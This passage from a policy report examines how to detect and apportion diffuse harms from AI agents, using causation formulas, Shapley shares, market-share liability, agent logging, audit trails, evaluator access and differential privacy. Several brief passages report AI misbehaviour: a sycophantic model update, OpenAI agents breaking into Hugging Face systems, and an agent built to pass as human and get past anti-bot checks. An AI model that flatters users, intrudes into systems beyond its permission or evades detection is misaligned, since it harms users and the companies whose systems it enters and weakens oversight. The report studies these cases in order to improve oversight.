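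The formulas also count only net extra cases. If AI caused 3,000 of the users' illnesses and prevented 1,000 others, the net increase would still be 2,000, but AI would have caused 25% of the 12,000 cases.

An exposure can also bring forward an illness that would have happened later. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and their twin dies later but before the study ends. Both people in the other pair survive. Half of each group has died by the end, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of causation of zero, even though the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group.

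*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision, therefore treats the formula's result as only a lower bound. A relative risk below 2 doesn't settle a case, and other evidence about the person may matter. For example, an average relative risk of 1.2 could mean that 5% of users have five times the normal risk and the rest have no extra risk. If doctors could identify the vulnerable 5%, the probability of causation would be 80% for them and zero for everyone else.

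Both formulas also give zero when ambient exposure harms users and non-users equally, as in the queue at the benefits office.

*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) argues that even with better data, the meaning of an attributable fraction is unclear until someone specifies how the exposure would be removed. If a chatbot closed, some of its users would talk to friends and others would switch to a rival chatbot, and the number of illnesses avoided would depend on how many did each.

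### When no single firm makes a difference

Courts usually apply the but-for test, under which a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose a loss of 90 occurs if at least two of three firms act, and all three do. If any one of them had not acted, the other two would still have caused the loss. The test therefore assigns zero to each firm, even though all three contributed to the loss.

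*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a case from the *Restatement*, an influential summary of US law. Three people carelessly lean on a parked car at the top of a mountain, and it rolls over the edge. Any two of them could have moved it, but one alone could not.

Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed another test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). This means the act belongs to a set of conditions that is enough to produce the harm but would not be enough without that act. Firms A and B together are enough to produce the loss, but B alone would have done no damage, so A is a cause. The same reasoning applies to B and C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts in the English-speaking world do impose liability in cases like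 this, whatever the but-for test implies.

The NESS test identifies the causes but doesn't divide the loss between them. To divide it, Ferey and Dehez use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It averages what each firm adds to the loss over every order in which the firms could have acted. In each of the six possible orders for three firms, the first firm does no damage, the second triggers the whole loss of 90, and the third adds nothing. Each firm is second in two of the six orders, so its share is 30.

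Shapley share = (90 + 90 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 30

The shares need not be equal. In another example from Ferey and Dehez, three firms pour chemicals into a fish pond, and the fish die if the total exceeds 75 units. Firm 1 pours in 50 units and the others 30 each, so the fish die only if firm 1 and at least one other firm pollute. The fish are worth 90, and three ways of dividing that loss give different results.

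| Firm | Units | But-for test | Shapley value | In proportion to units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 60 | 41 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 24.5 |

Investigators can test how many units kill the fish, but no measurement of the pond could show that firm 1's true share is 60 rather than 41, because the Shapley value is a rule for dividing the loss. The main argument for it is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions at once: the shares add up to the whole loss, a firm that never makes a difference pays nothing, firms with identical roles pay the same, and a firm pays the same total whether a court considers two separate harms together or one at a time.

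These conditions are reasonable, but they have consequences that a court may dislike. Suppose firm 1 splits into two companies that each pour in 25 units. Any three of the four companies are now needed to kill the fish, so each pays a quarter of the loss. The two halves of firm 1 together pay 45 instead of 60, although the pond contains the same chemicals. An AI company could reduce its share in the same way by running its agents through subsidiaries.

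In *How to Share Joint Liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) treat the division as a normative question. They allow a court to give the firms different weights, for example because one behaved worse, and point out that the weights can be inferred from a court's division. Even without weights, the calculation requires an estimate of the damage that every possible group of firms would have done, although only one group actually acted. Three firms form seven possible groups, and 20 firms form more than a million.

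### Market shares in place of missing records

Courts have sometimes divided responsibility without knowing who harmed whom. The best-known precedent is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), on DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer at least 10 or 12 years later. About 200 companies made the drug from the same formula, pharmacists often used whichever brand was in stock, and manufacturers kept no record of who took their pills. Judith Sindell couldn't prove which company made the drug her mother took, and the trial court had dismissed her case.

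The higher court voted four to three to let the case proceed. If Sindell sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would have to pay its own share of any damages unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

The dissenting judges objected that a company might pay for an illness it very probably did not cause. That is true of any single case, but over many cases a company's total payments roughly match the harm it caused. If 1,000 women each have a loss of $1 million, a company with 20% of the market pays each of them $200,000, or $200 million in total. It would have paid the same amount if its own pills had harmed 200 of the women and it had compensated them in full.

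Market-share liability relies on the products being equally dangerous, so it needs sales records but no model of how each company's pills spread through the population. The plaintiff must still prove general causation, and some courts have limited its use.

### From warming to one company's emissions

In climate science, the fraction of attributable risk is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the risk with warming divided by the risk without it. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, it accounts for (3 − 1)/3, or two-thirds, of the risk. A company that produced 3% of all emissions might be responsible for 3% of two-thirds, or 2%, of the damage.

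Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, argue that this multiplication can mislead because damage doesn't always rise in proportion to emissions and the timing of emissions matters. They instead apply a but-for test to each company by simulating the climate with and without its emissions.

The emissions data come from a public database of 111 large oil, gas and coal producers, compiled from sources such as companies' regulatory filings. A simplified climate model converts each company's emissions into a change in global temperature. Statistical relationships drawn from 80 runs of larger models then give the change in the five hottest days of the year in each region. Another model, fitted to past economic data, estimates the lost income.

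Worldwide losses attributed to Chevron between 1991 and 2020 are estimated at $1.98 trillion, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. Estimates for single events are less certain. For the 2010 Russian heatwave, Chevron's estimated effect ranges from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

The but-for test works here because there is no single threshold. Each additional percentage point of global emissions adds about $834 billion in losses, so removing one company's emissions reduces the total. The same method would have found no effect in the case of the three firms.

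The estimates also depend on choices that scientists can't settle with evidence. For a company responsible for 5% of emissions, losses are $4.2 trillion if counting starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, when scientists were reaching a consensus on climate change. Callahan and Mankin attribute the emissions from burning fuel to the company that produced it, although one could attribute them to the drivers and power stations that burned it. The estimates leave out the benefits of the energy.

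The method has not yet succeeded in court. As of May 2025, no climate lawsuit anywhere had led to liability damages (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability*). In October 2026, the US Supreme Court heard Boulder, Colorado's case against oil companies. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). After the hearing, Ford (2026) considered the outcome open in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*.

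In a brief supporting the companies, the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre, argues that no science can trace a defendant's products to a harm in Colorado, and that if the reasoning applies to one oil company, it applies to everyone. The simulations partly address the first point, since they estimate a difference without tracing any molecules. The second is harder to answer, because everyone who burns fuel contributes to warming. A court has to decide which contributors should pay, and it would have to do the same for harms from AI.

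### Providers, deployers, users and tools

Several parties can affect a single action by an AI agent. Suppose an agent pays $500 to the wrong company. The user's instruction was ambiguous, the provider's model guessed between two similar names, the deployer had turned off the confirmation step, and the payment tool didn't check the name against the account number. If any of the four had acted differently, the user would still have the money. The but-for test therefore makes each party a cause of the whole $500 loss, and the amounts attributed to the four add up to $2,000. The Shapley value divides the $500 equally, assigning $125 to each party, because the loss required all four.

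A court might reasonably reject an equal split if the tool's maker could have added a check at almost no cost. Ferey and Dehez (2016) show in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that a weighted Shapley value matches the *Restatement*'s proposed two steps, dividing a loss first by causation and then by responsibility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that frees an earlier party from liability if a later person causes the harm intentionally or, sometimes, recklessly. A later user's carelessness doesn't normally free the earlier party. In most diffuse harms the users mean no harm, so the rule would rarely protect a provider.

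Investigators can rerun an AI agent, which they can't do with the climate. They could repeat the payment with a clearer instruction, the confirmation step turned on or a different model, and see which changes prevent the mistake. This requires the original model, the deployer's settings and the tool's replies, and rare mistakes take many runs to reproduce. The result also depends on what replaces the original model. If investigators use a rival model with the same flaw, the mistake will still happen and the original provider will seem to have made no difference.

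The choice of whom to include matters most when many firms share a model. In the earlier example, a bond collapses if at least four of ten firms sell it on the same day. If all ten sell and a court considers only the firms, the Shapley value gives each 10% of the loss. But the court might also include the provider, because the firms would not have sold together without its model. The provider then completes the cause whenever at least four firms come before it in the order, which happens in seven of its 11 possible positions. Its share is 7/11, or 64%, and each firm's share falls below 4%.

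Market shares would be easier to calculate, but AI models aren't interchangeable the way DES pills were. Suppose provider A handles 40% of payments and its agents make one costly mistake per 100,000 payments, while provider B handles 60% and its agents make one per 10,000. Provider A causes about 6% of the mistakes but would pay 40% of the damages. Splitting the damages according to use alone would remove much of the reward for building a safer model. Multiplying each provider's use by its error rate would be fairer, but somebody would have to measure those rates.

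### Open models

Anyone can download an open model, change it and run it on their own computer. The developer may be well known, but no central record shows how many copies are running, what they do or who has altered them, and download counts are a poor substitute.

Open models weaken each of these methods. Rerunning an agent requires the exact version that acted, and calculating a company's market share requires the size of the whole market. If open models account for an unknown part of all use, a court can't calculate the shares of the companies it can identify. Even if the court knew that part was 30%, victims who could sue only those companies would recover at most 70% of their losses. The California court also refused to hold the whole drug industry jointly responsible on the ground that its companies followed common safety standards, partly because of an earlier warning that such a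 rule might be unreasonable for an industry of countless small producers. The people who run open models are similarly numerous and small.

A government can divide responsibility for some harms without knowing which model ran. It could charge data centres for pollution according to their electricity use and its source, and the charge would cover open models running there too. Callahan and Mankin point to a Vermont law that makes polluters pay for climate damage without a separate lawsuit for each harm. For wrong payments or bond sales, there is no measure of each contributor's share as simple as metered electricity use.

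For those harms, a court could follow *Sindell* and require defendants to prove that they were not involved. A deployer that logged each agent's identity and actions could show that none of its agents had sold the bond, while one that kept no logs would have to pay a share of the damages.

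## What deployed agents would have to record

A deployer's log can show that its agents didn't sell a bond only if it records who sold what and when. Investigators looking for diffuse harm also need other facts, which depend on the methods they plan to use. In the table, a counterparty is whoever is on the other side of an action, such as the shop an agent pays. A linkage key is a code for matching one person's or firm's records across organisations without using a name.

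| Method | Fields it needs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reports | Number of actions by provider, task type and month | Turn a count of reports into a rate |
| Weekly monitoring | Time, place, task type | Date a rise and find where it began |
| Linked records and cohorts | Linkage key, time, task type, model version | Compare people's exposure with later illness or debt |
| Trials and staggered releases | Linkage key, version or setting in use, time, place | Check who really received the exposure |
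| Bans, outages and uneven adoption | Time, place, deployer, model version | Compare exposed firms or places with unexposed ones |
| Traces in public text | Model version, date and web address of published text | Measure AI's share without guessing from vocabulary |
| Market indicators | Time, deployer, model version, tools, counterparty | Test whether firms that sell together share a model |
| Environmental accounts | Energy or chip time, data centre, hour | Estimate emissions where they occur |
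| Dividing responsibility | Provider, deployer, model version, settings, tools, counterparty | Rerun the action and calculate shares |

A log has to describe ordinary actions well enough for someone to count and compare them later, and none of these fields records whether an action was harmful. For the first row, a provider could publish monthly totals instead of giving access to individual records.

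### What fails without the model version

Suppose agents make 10 million payments a month and get one in 10,000 wrong, which is 1,000 mistakes a month. The provider then moves a tenth of the payments to a new version of its model that makes mistakes three times as often.

Mistakes in the next month = 9,000,000 × 1/10,000 + 1,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 900 + 300 = 1,200

Chance variation in the monthly count is only about 32, so a monitor would easily detect the rise. But a new scam or a busy shopping season could also have caused it. If the logs include the model version, analysts can see that the error rate tripled on the new version and stayed the same on the old one. Without that field, they can't tell which payments the new version handled, or whether ten firms that sold the same bond were all running one model.

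An agent's records would have to identify the exact version of its model, because a product's name can stay the same when the model changes. After OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, for example, the model was still called GPT-4o. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that an agent's ID include its software version and a cryptographic hash of the model's parameters. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single parameter produces a completely different code.

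A hash identifies a version exactly but doesn't show that two versions are related. If two banks each make small adjustments to the same open model, the hashes will have nothing in common, although the models may still sell assets on the same days. So the log also needs the name of the original model. Deployers who reach a model over the internet can't supply either field themselves, so the provider would have to send both with every response.

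### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It also discusses diffuse harm. For example, an agent that screens and hires job candidates may be biased in a way that is hard to notice at one company, and the worst effects may be apparent only across many.

The first measure is an agent identifier, which lets others recognize that they are dealing with an agent and perhaps which one. It could be a watermark on an image or an extra line in a request to a website. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent. It could also link to an "agent card" that describes the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it.

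In real-time monitoring, software checks actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. It doesn't require stored records, so some cloud companies offer it to business customers who don't want their conversations kept. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit. Chan and colleagues suggest it could also combine information from many agents, for example by watching for correlated price changes that might indicate collusion. But a monitor that keeps no records can't help investigators with a harm that nobody had thought of when the action took place.

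Activity logs, the third measure, record an agent's inputs and outputs. Deployers and the companies whose tools the agent uses can both keep them. A deployer can see the agent's whole task, while a payment company, for example, sees what happened to the payment. Chan and colleagues add that investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents, because an agent can create others to do part of its work, and a user can replace one agent with another that has the same instructions and memory.

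Later proposals focus on identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes identity binding, which connects an agent's actions to a person or company; certification, which gives assurance about how the agent behaves; and agent IDs, which hold this information. For instance, an internet phone call made by an agent could carry the identity of the person who controls it. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes registries where agents can look up one another's cryptographic keys and capabilities. These registries may also store audit logs.

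These proposals don't yet form a common standard. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the full chain of delegation from a user to an agent and then to any other agents it may instruct. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software, already defines fields for the model, the tools called and the amount of text processed. Developers use it mainly to debug software and control costs, so it is less helpful for finding out whom an action affected. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting a general standard for AI system logging.

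### How many agents can be identified

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025.

| What the developer documents | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A stable name and range of internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Web requests that resemble those of an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| A cryptographic signature on each web request | 1 |
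| No default practice of telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm where a request came from, but the signature identifies the product, not the user or the model version.

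The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries, so some agents may keep better records than the index shows. But a detailed trace on a user's screen isn't necessarily stored as a log. The figures are also now a year old.

Developers have a reason not to identify their agents, because websites can block agents they recognise. One company in the index advertises that its agent browses "like a human" and gets past anti-bot systems. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because the company's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant acting for a user works just like a human assistant. Either way, a website can't count the agents visiting it if it can't distinguish them from people.

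Almost all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. That would at least make logging easier to improve, since three companies could supply the exact model version for most of the agents.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US stock markets already have a log that covers thousands of firms. It originated in the response to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. No single record showed what had happened, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, had to gather data on more than 19 billion traded shares and on quotes for over 7,800 securities, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). The crash took up less than an hour of trading, but the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, needed almost five months to explain it. They released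 their final report on 30 September, as the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* shows.

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the regulators concluded one trader's algorithm had triggered the crash. The algorithm was selling 75,000 futures contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so heavier trading made it sell faster.

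In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to plan a Consolidated Audit Trail (Federal Register, 2012). The SEC assessed existing sources of market data for accuracy, completeness, accessibility and timeliness, and found them deficient. One source, for example, identified customers but omitted every order that didn't lead to a trade.

The Consolidated Audit Trail records when a broker or exchange receives, passes on, changes, cancels or carries out an order for US shares or listed options. Each firm gives the order its own identifier, and the central database links these identifiers to form a single history of the order. Firms report by 8 a.m. the next day, and regulators get corrected and linked data within six days, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

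The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges declared the trail complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the trail would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges' original budget for 2025 was $248 million. The increase is partly because the trail received 154 trillion records in 2024, while the exchanges had planned for 14.6 trillion a year. Cuts have brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

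Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the funding rules, mainly because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes a temporary replacement that divides the cost of each trade equally among an exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. An industry group, the American Securities Association, has challenged the replacement too.

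Privacy has been just as contentious. The original plan would have collected customers' social security numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth. The SEC gradually dropped these requirements, and the trail now identifies each customer only by a code. A broker transforms the customer's social security or tax number into an intermediate value, and a separate, isolated system turns that value into the code. The same person gets the same code at every broker, so regulators can follow that person's trades across the market, but they have to ask a broker for the name. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may have several government IDs and so receive several codes.

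A similar code could serve as the linkage key for AI logs. The formula that produces it has to depend on a secret that the people analysing the data don't hold. Without that secret, anyone who knew the formula could find the nine-digit number behind a code, because a computer can quickly try all billion possible values.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it, and funding it with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the head of the American Securities Association welcomed the plan and called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and the SEC is accepting comments until 25 January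 2027 (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)).

Even a complete trail has gaps that matter for detecting diffuse harm. It doesn't cover futures, so it would not contain the sale that regulators blamed for the Flash Crash. It was also not designed to show which AI model chose a trade. EU rules come closer. Since 2018, firms there have had to report a code for the algorithm behind an investment decision. But each firm assigns its own codes, so two firms running the same model would report different ones.

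### One code for each company

The 2008 financial crisis led to a simpler kind of record. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, other firms and their regulators struggled to add up what Lehman owed the firms. It had a great many subsidiaries, and different databases listed the same subsidiary under different names. Governments responded by creating the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that refers to one company everywhere. A public register shows who holds each code, and usually which company owns the holder.

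Agent logs could use this code for the deployer and for any counterparty that has one. The ownership data would help a court deal with a company that ran its agents through several subsidiaries to reduce its share of a loss. The code doesn't identify a model or a private person, and its register entry can be out of date because many companies don't renew their entries every year as they are supposed to.

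Adoption grew quickly when EU rules made the identifier a condition of trading from 2018. A voluntary agent identifier might need a similar push, for example from banks that refuse payments from agents without one.

### Storing a billion actions a day

Suppose agents take a billion actions a day and cloud storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month. One design keeps all the new text for each action, perhaps 20 kilobytes, or about 3,000 words. The other keeps only coded fields like those in the first table, which might take 200 bytes per action.

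| | Raw text | Coded fields |
|---|---|---|
| Storage per day | 20 terabytes | 0.2 terabytes |
| Storage per year | 7,300 terabytes | 73 terabytes |
| Yearly cost of keeping one year's logs | $1.75 million | $17,500 |

The raw log would be about 25 times as large if it repeated earlier text each time the model reprocessed it, assuming that 96% of the text is repeated, as in Hausfather's coding sessions. A large AI company could afford to store either version.

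Linking and correcting records probably costs more than storing them. The Consolidated Audit Trail handles roughly 600 billion events per trading day. If each event also took 200 bytes, storing a year's events would cost about $7 million, a small part of the trail's budget. A billion agent actions would not be an unusual load for a system of that size.

Coded fields are cheaper to keep than raw text and expose less about people, but they contain only what somebody thought to include. No one would have had a field for sycophancy before 2025. With the raw text, investigators can measure something new later and check whether a trend is real or comes from a change in the software that assigns the codes. A reasonable compromise is to keep coded fields for every action and raw text for a small sample.

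### What a sample can't show

Sampling works well for common patterns. If agents take a billion actions a day, a random 1% sample contains 10 million of them. If one action in 10,000 goes wrong, the sample includes about 1,000 mistakes, enough to estimate the rate to within a few per cent. The provider still has to record the total number of actions.

Random sampling works badly when investigators have to connect records. If an AI provider and a bank each independently keep a random 1% of payments, both will have a record of only one payment in 10,000. If a person's agent takes 500 actions a year, the sample will include about five of them, too few to follow that person's exposure. And if ten firms sell a bond on the same day and each sale has a 1% chance of being logged, the chance of seeing at least four of the sales is about two in a million.

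Sampling people instead of actions solves part of this problem. For example, every organisation could keep all records for anyone whose linkage key ends in 00. This would still cover 1% of users, but the AI provider and the bank would have complete histories of the same people. For markets, regulators would need the coded record of every trade.

### Central or local storage

The Consolidated Audit Trail keeps its data in one place, while Sentinel leaves medical records with its data partners. Local storage would avoid a single store of everyone's activity and would still be enough to answer many questions. For example, each firm could report how many times its agents sold a certain bond each day, and a regulator could add up the counts without seeing any other trade.

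Following one action through several organisations is harder when each one stores its own logs. Before the consolidated audit trail, the SEC found that regulators sometimes couldn't join records because the sources had no sufficiently detailed fields in common. Local logs therefore need the same format, the same linkage keys and reasonably accurate clocks from the start. A clock error of one minute does no harm when measuring waiting times at a benefits office, but an error of one second could make it impossible to tell which trading agent sold first.

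### Records that expire before the harm appears

Chan and colleagues warn that finding delayed and diffuse harms may require keeping logs long after the agent is gone. Commercial providers tend to keep them for shorter periods. Chan and colleagues cite a Google service whose "no-logging" option kept logs for 72 hours, and other providers let business customers delete logs after a certain time. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs from high-risk systems. Even the SEC decided in March 2026 to let the exchanges delete audit trail data after three years to save money.

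The cancers caused by DES took more than a decade to appear. If an AI-related illness took only three years to appear and providers deleted logs after six months, the records of exposure would have been gone for two and a half years when the first patients fell ill. Investigators would have to ask patients which assistant they had used and how often, and people who are ill may remember their use differently from people who are well.

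Providers could delete raw text after some weeks and coded records after some years, and keep only yearly summaries of each person's use for decades. A summary could list which models the person used, for what kinds of task and for how many hours. At one kilobyte each, summaries for a billion people would take one terabyte a year, so 30 years of them would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. The summaries would still be sensitive, since they might show that someone had spent a year asking about depression.

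Summaries also lose the order of events within a year. They would be enough to study a disease that develops slowly, but not to learn whether a person's mood worsened before or after they began using a chatbot heavily. A cohort study could keep detailed records for participants who consent.

### Agents that nobody logs

Anyone can avoid logging by running an open model on their own computer. People who want to escape detection would do this, and so might many who simply prefer privacy.

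Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help detect large deployments, which are noticeable because they use so much of it. This is less useful for detecting diffuse harm, which could come from a million people each running one agent on a laptop.

The organisations that agents deal with are a better source. A local agent still needs a bank to make a payment, an exchange to sell a share and a government website to file a claim. These organisations already record the time, the amount and the account, whichever model the agent uses. They could also record whether an agent took the action and ask for its identifier. Chan and colleagues point out that these organisations could refuse requests from agents that don't provide one.

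Comparing the two sets of records would also show how much agent activity goes unlogged. If banks count 10 million payments by agents in a month and AI providers' logs contain 7 million of them, agents outside those logs made the other 3 million. That difference would give a court the estimate of open models' share it needs to divide damages by market share.

The estimate depends on banks being able to recognise agents. Some agents imitate ordinary browsers, and a bank that counted their payments as human would underestimate the unlogged share. An agent's owner could also report the wrong model, and a cryptographic signature wouldn't reveal this because it proves only who signed the request.

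Some exposure is not visible to any other organisation. A person who talks every evening for a year to a chatbot that runs on their own laptop leaves no record with a bank, a website or an AI provider. To study what happens to such people, researchers would have to recruit them and ask.

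## Access, privacy and legal duties

Most providers keep some record of what their chatbots and agents do, but few outsiders can examine those records, and hardly anybody has a duty to search them for slow harm. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users raises their yearly rate of depression from 1% to 1.05%, adding 50,000 cases, even though every answer looks acceptable. Four arrangements might help someone detect this kind of harm.

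| Arrangement | Who sees individual records | Main weakness for slow harms |
|---|---|---|
| The provider analyses its own logs | Only the provider | It chooses the questions and needn't publish the answers |
| Outside evaluators work inside the company | Evaluators whom the company accepts | The company has to agree to the scope |
| Researchers get secure access | Researchers whom a regulator approves | Each project needs its own application |
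| Data holders answer queries with totals only | Nobody new | Small groups and repeated queries give poor answers |

Providers can analyze their own logs faster than anyone else can, and much of what the public knows about chatbot use comes from these analyses, including Anthropic's figures on disempowerment and OpenAI's on suicidal planning. Outsiders can't check these figures against the logs. A provider that found a link between chatbot use and depression would also have a financial reason to doubt the result, and would have no medical records to test it with.

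### What embedded evaluators examine

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the six METR staff members' findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them.

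These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects of the assessments as model alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for another team, which will spend six weeks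 reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

Critics told NPR that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge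 but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

None of the published scopes covers slow social harm. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest, but its staff will read transcripts from training and test runs. To learn whether users become depressed, they would need real users' conversations and some measure of those users' health. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a similar focus, with monitoring of the agents a company uses internally, controls on those agents, and alignment as the minimum. This is a sensible priority for risks that could be sudden and severe, and six weeks is too short for a cohort study. Embedded evaluators could still help detect slow harms by checking a provider's published usage figures against its logs.

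Evaluators who get access may still be unable to make sense of what they see. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that METR received more than 1,000 transcripts, needed AI to analyse them, and struggled to verify the findings in the time available. METR also acknowledged that some of its drafting and redaction judgements were influenced by concern about whether developers would invite future investigations, though it stood by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry could investigate without the developer's invitation.

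### A legal right for researchers

The best test of such a right is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and explain how they will keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include effects on elections, public health and mental well-being. Its scope therefore includes slow harms, which the evaluator agreements do not cover.

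Once the regulator approves a request, the platform has to provide the data. It can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but then it must propose an alternative.

The largest platforms came under the EU's Digital Services Act in August 2023, but researchers could not apply for non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The right to publicly visible data started earlier but met resistance. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made requesting this data so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, two years after opening the investigation.

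An AI assistant comes under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT's search feature has enough users to qualify, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025. Even if it were designated, researchers studying depression would need a separate agreement with whoever holds the medical records.

### Totals with noise added

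Sentinel's partners return only totals instead of sharing patients' files, but totals can also reveal private facts. If a provider reports that 12 people in a village asked about depression, and that 11 people other than the postmaster did, anyone who sees both totals can work out that the postmaster asked.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of a result.

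Probability of a result with your data ≤ e^ε × probability of that result without your data

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, including your data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. Laplace noise, a common choice for counts, meets the limit when it has the following standard deviation.

Noise = √2 × largest change one person can make / ε

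If the query counts people, one person can change the answer by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise is about 1.4. Noise of that size makes no practical difference to a count of 3 million, but the 12 villagers might appear as 10 or 14. If the query counts actions and one person may have taken 500, the noise is about 700, which is still tiny compared with a total in the billions.

Repeating a query for years increases the privacy loss, because each answer reveals a little more about the same people and the ε values add up. If the total ε is limited to 1, a weekly count over ten years has to divide it among 520 queries.

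Noise in each weekly count = √2 × 520 ≈ 735

To detect the rise in depression, a comparison needs about 640,000 users, among whom the chatbot would cause 320 extra cases a year. Noise of 735, added for privacy, would hide those cases. Advanced methods can reduce the noise to roughly 100 if investigators accept a one-in-a-million chance that the privacy guarantee fails. Checking once a year would take only ten queries, with noise of about 14 each, but investigators might then wait a year to see a rise. Counting cases separately in 1,000 districts needs no extra noise because each person lives in only one district, but counting 1,000 illnesses separately may need much more because one person can have several.

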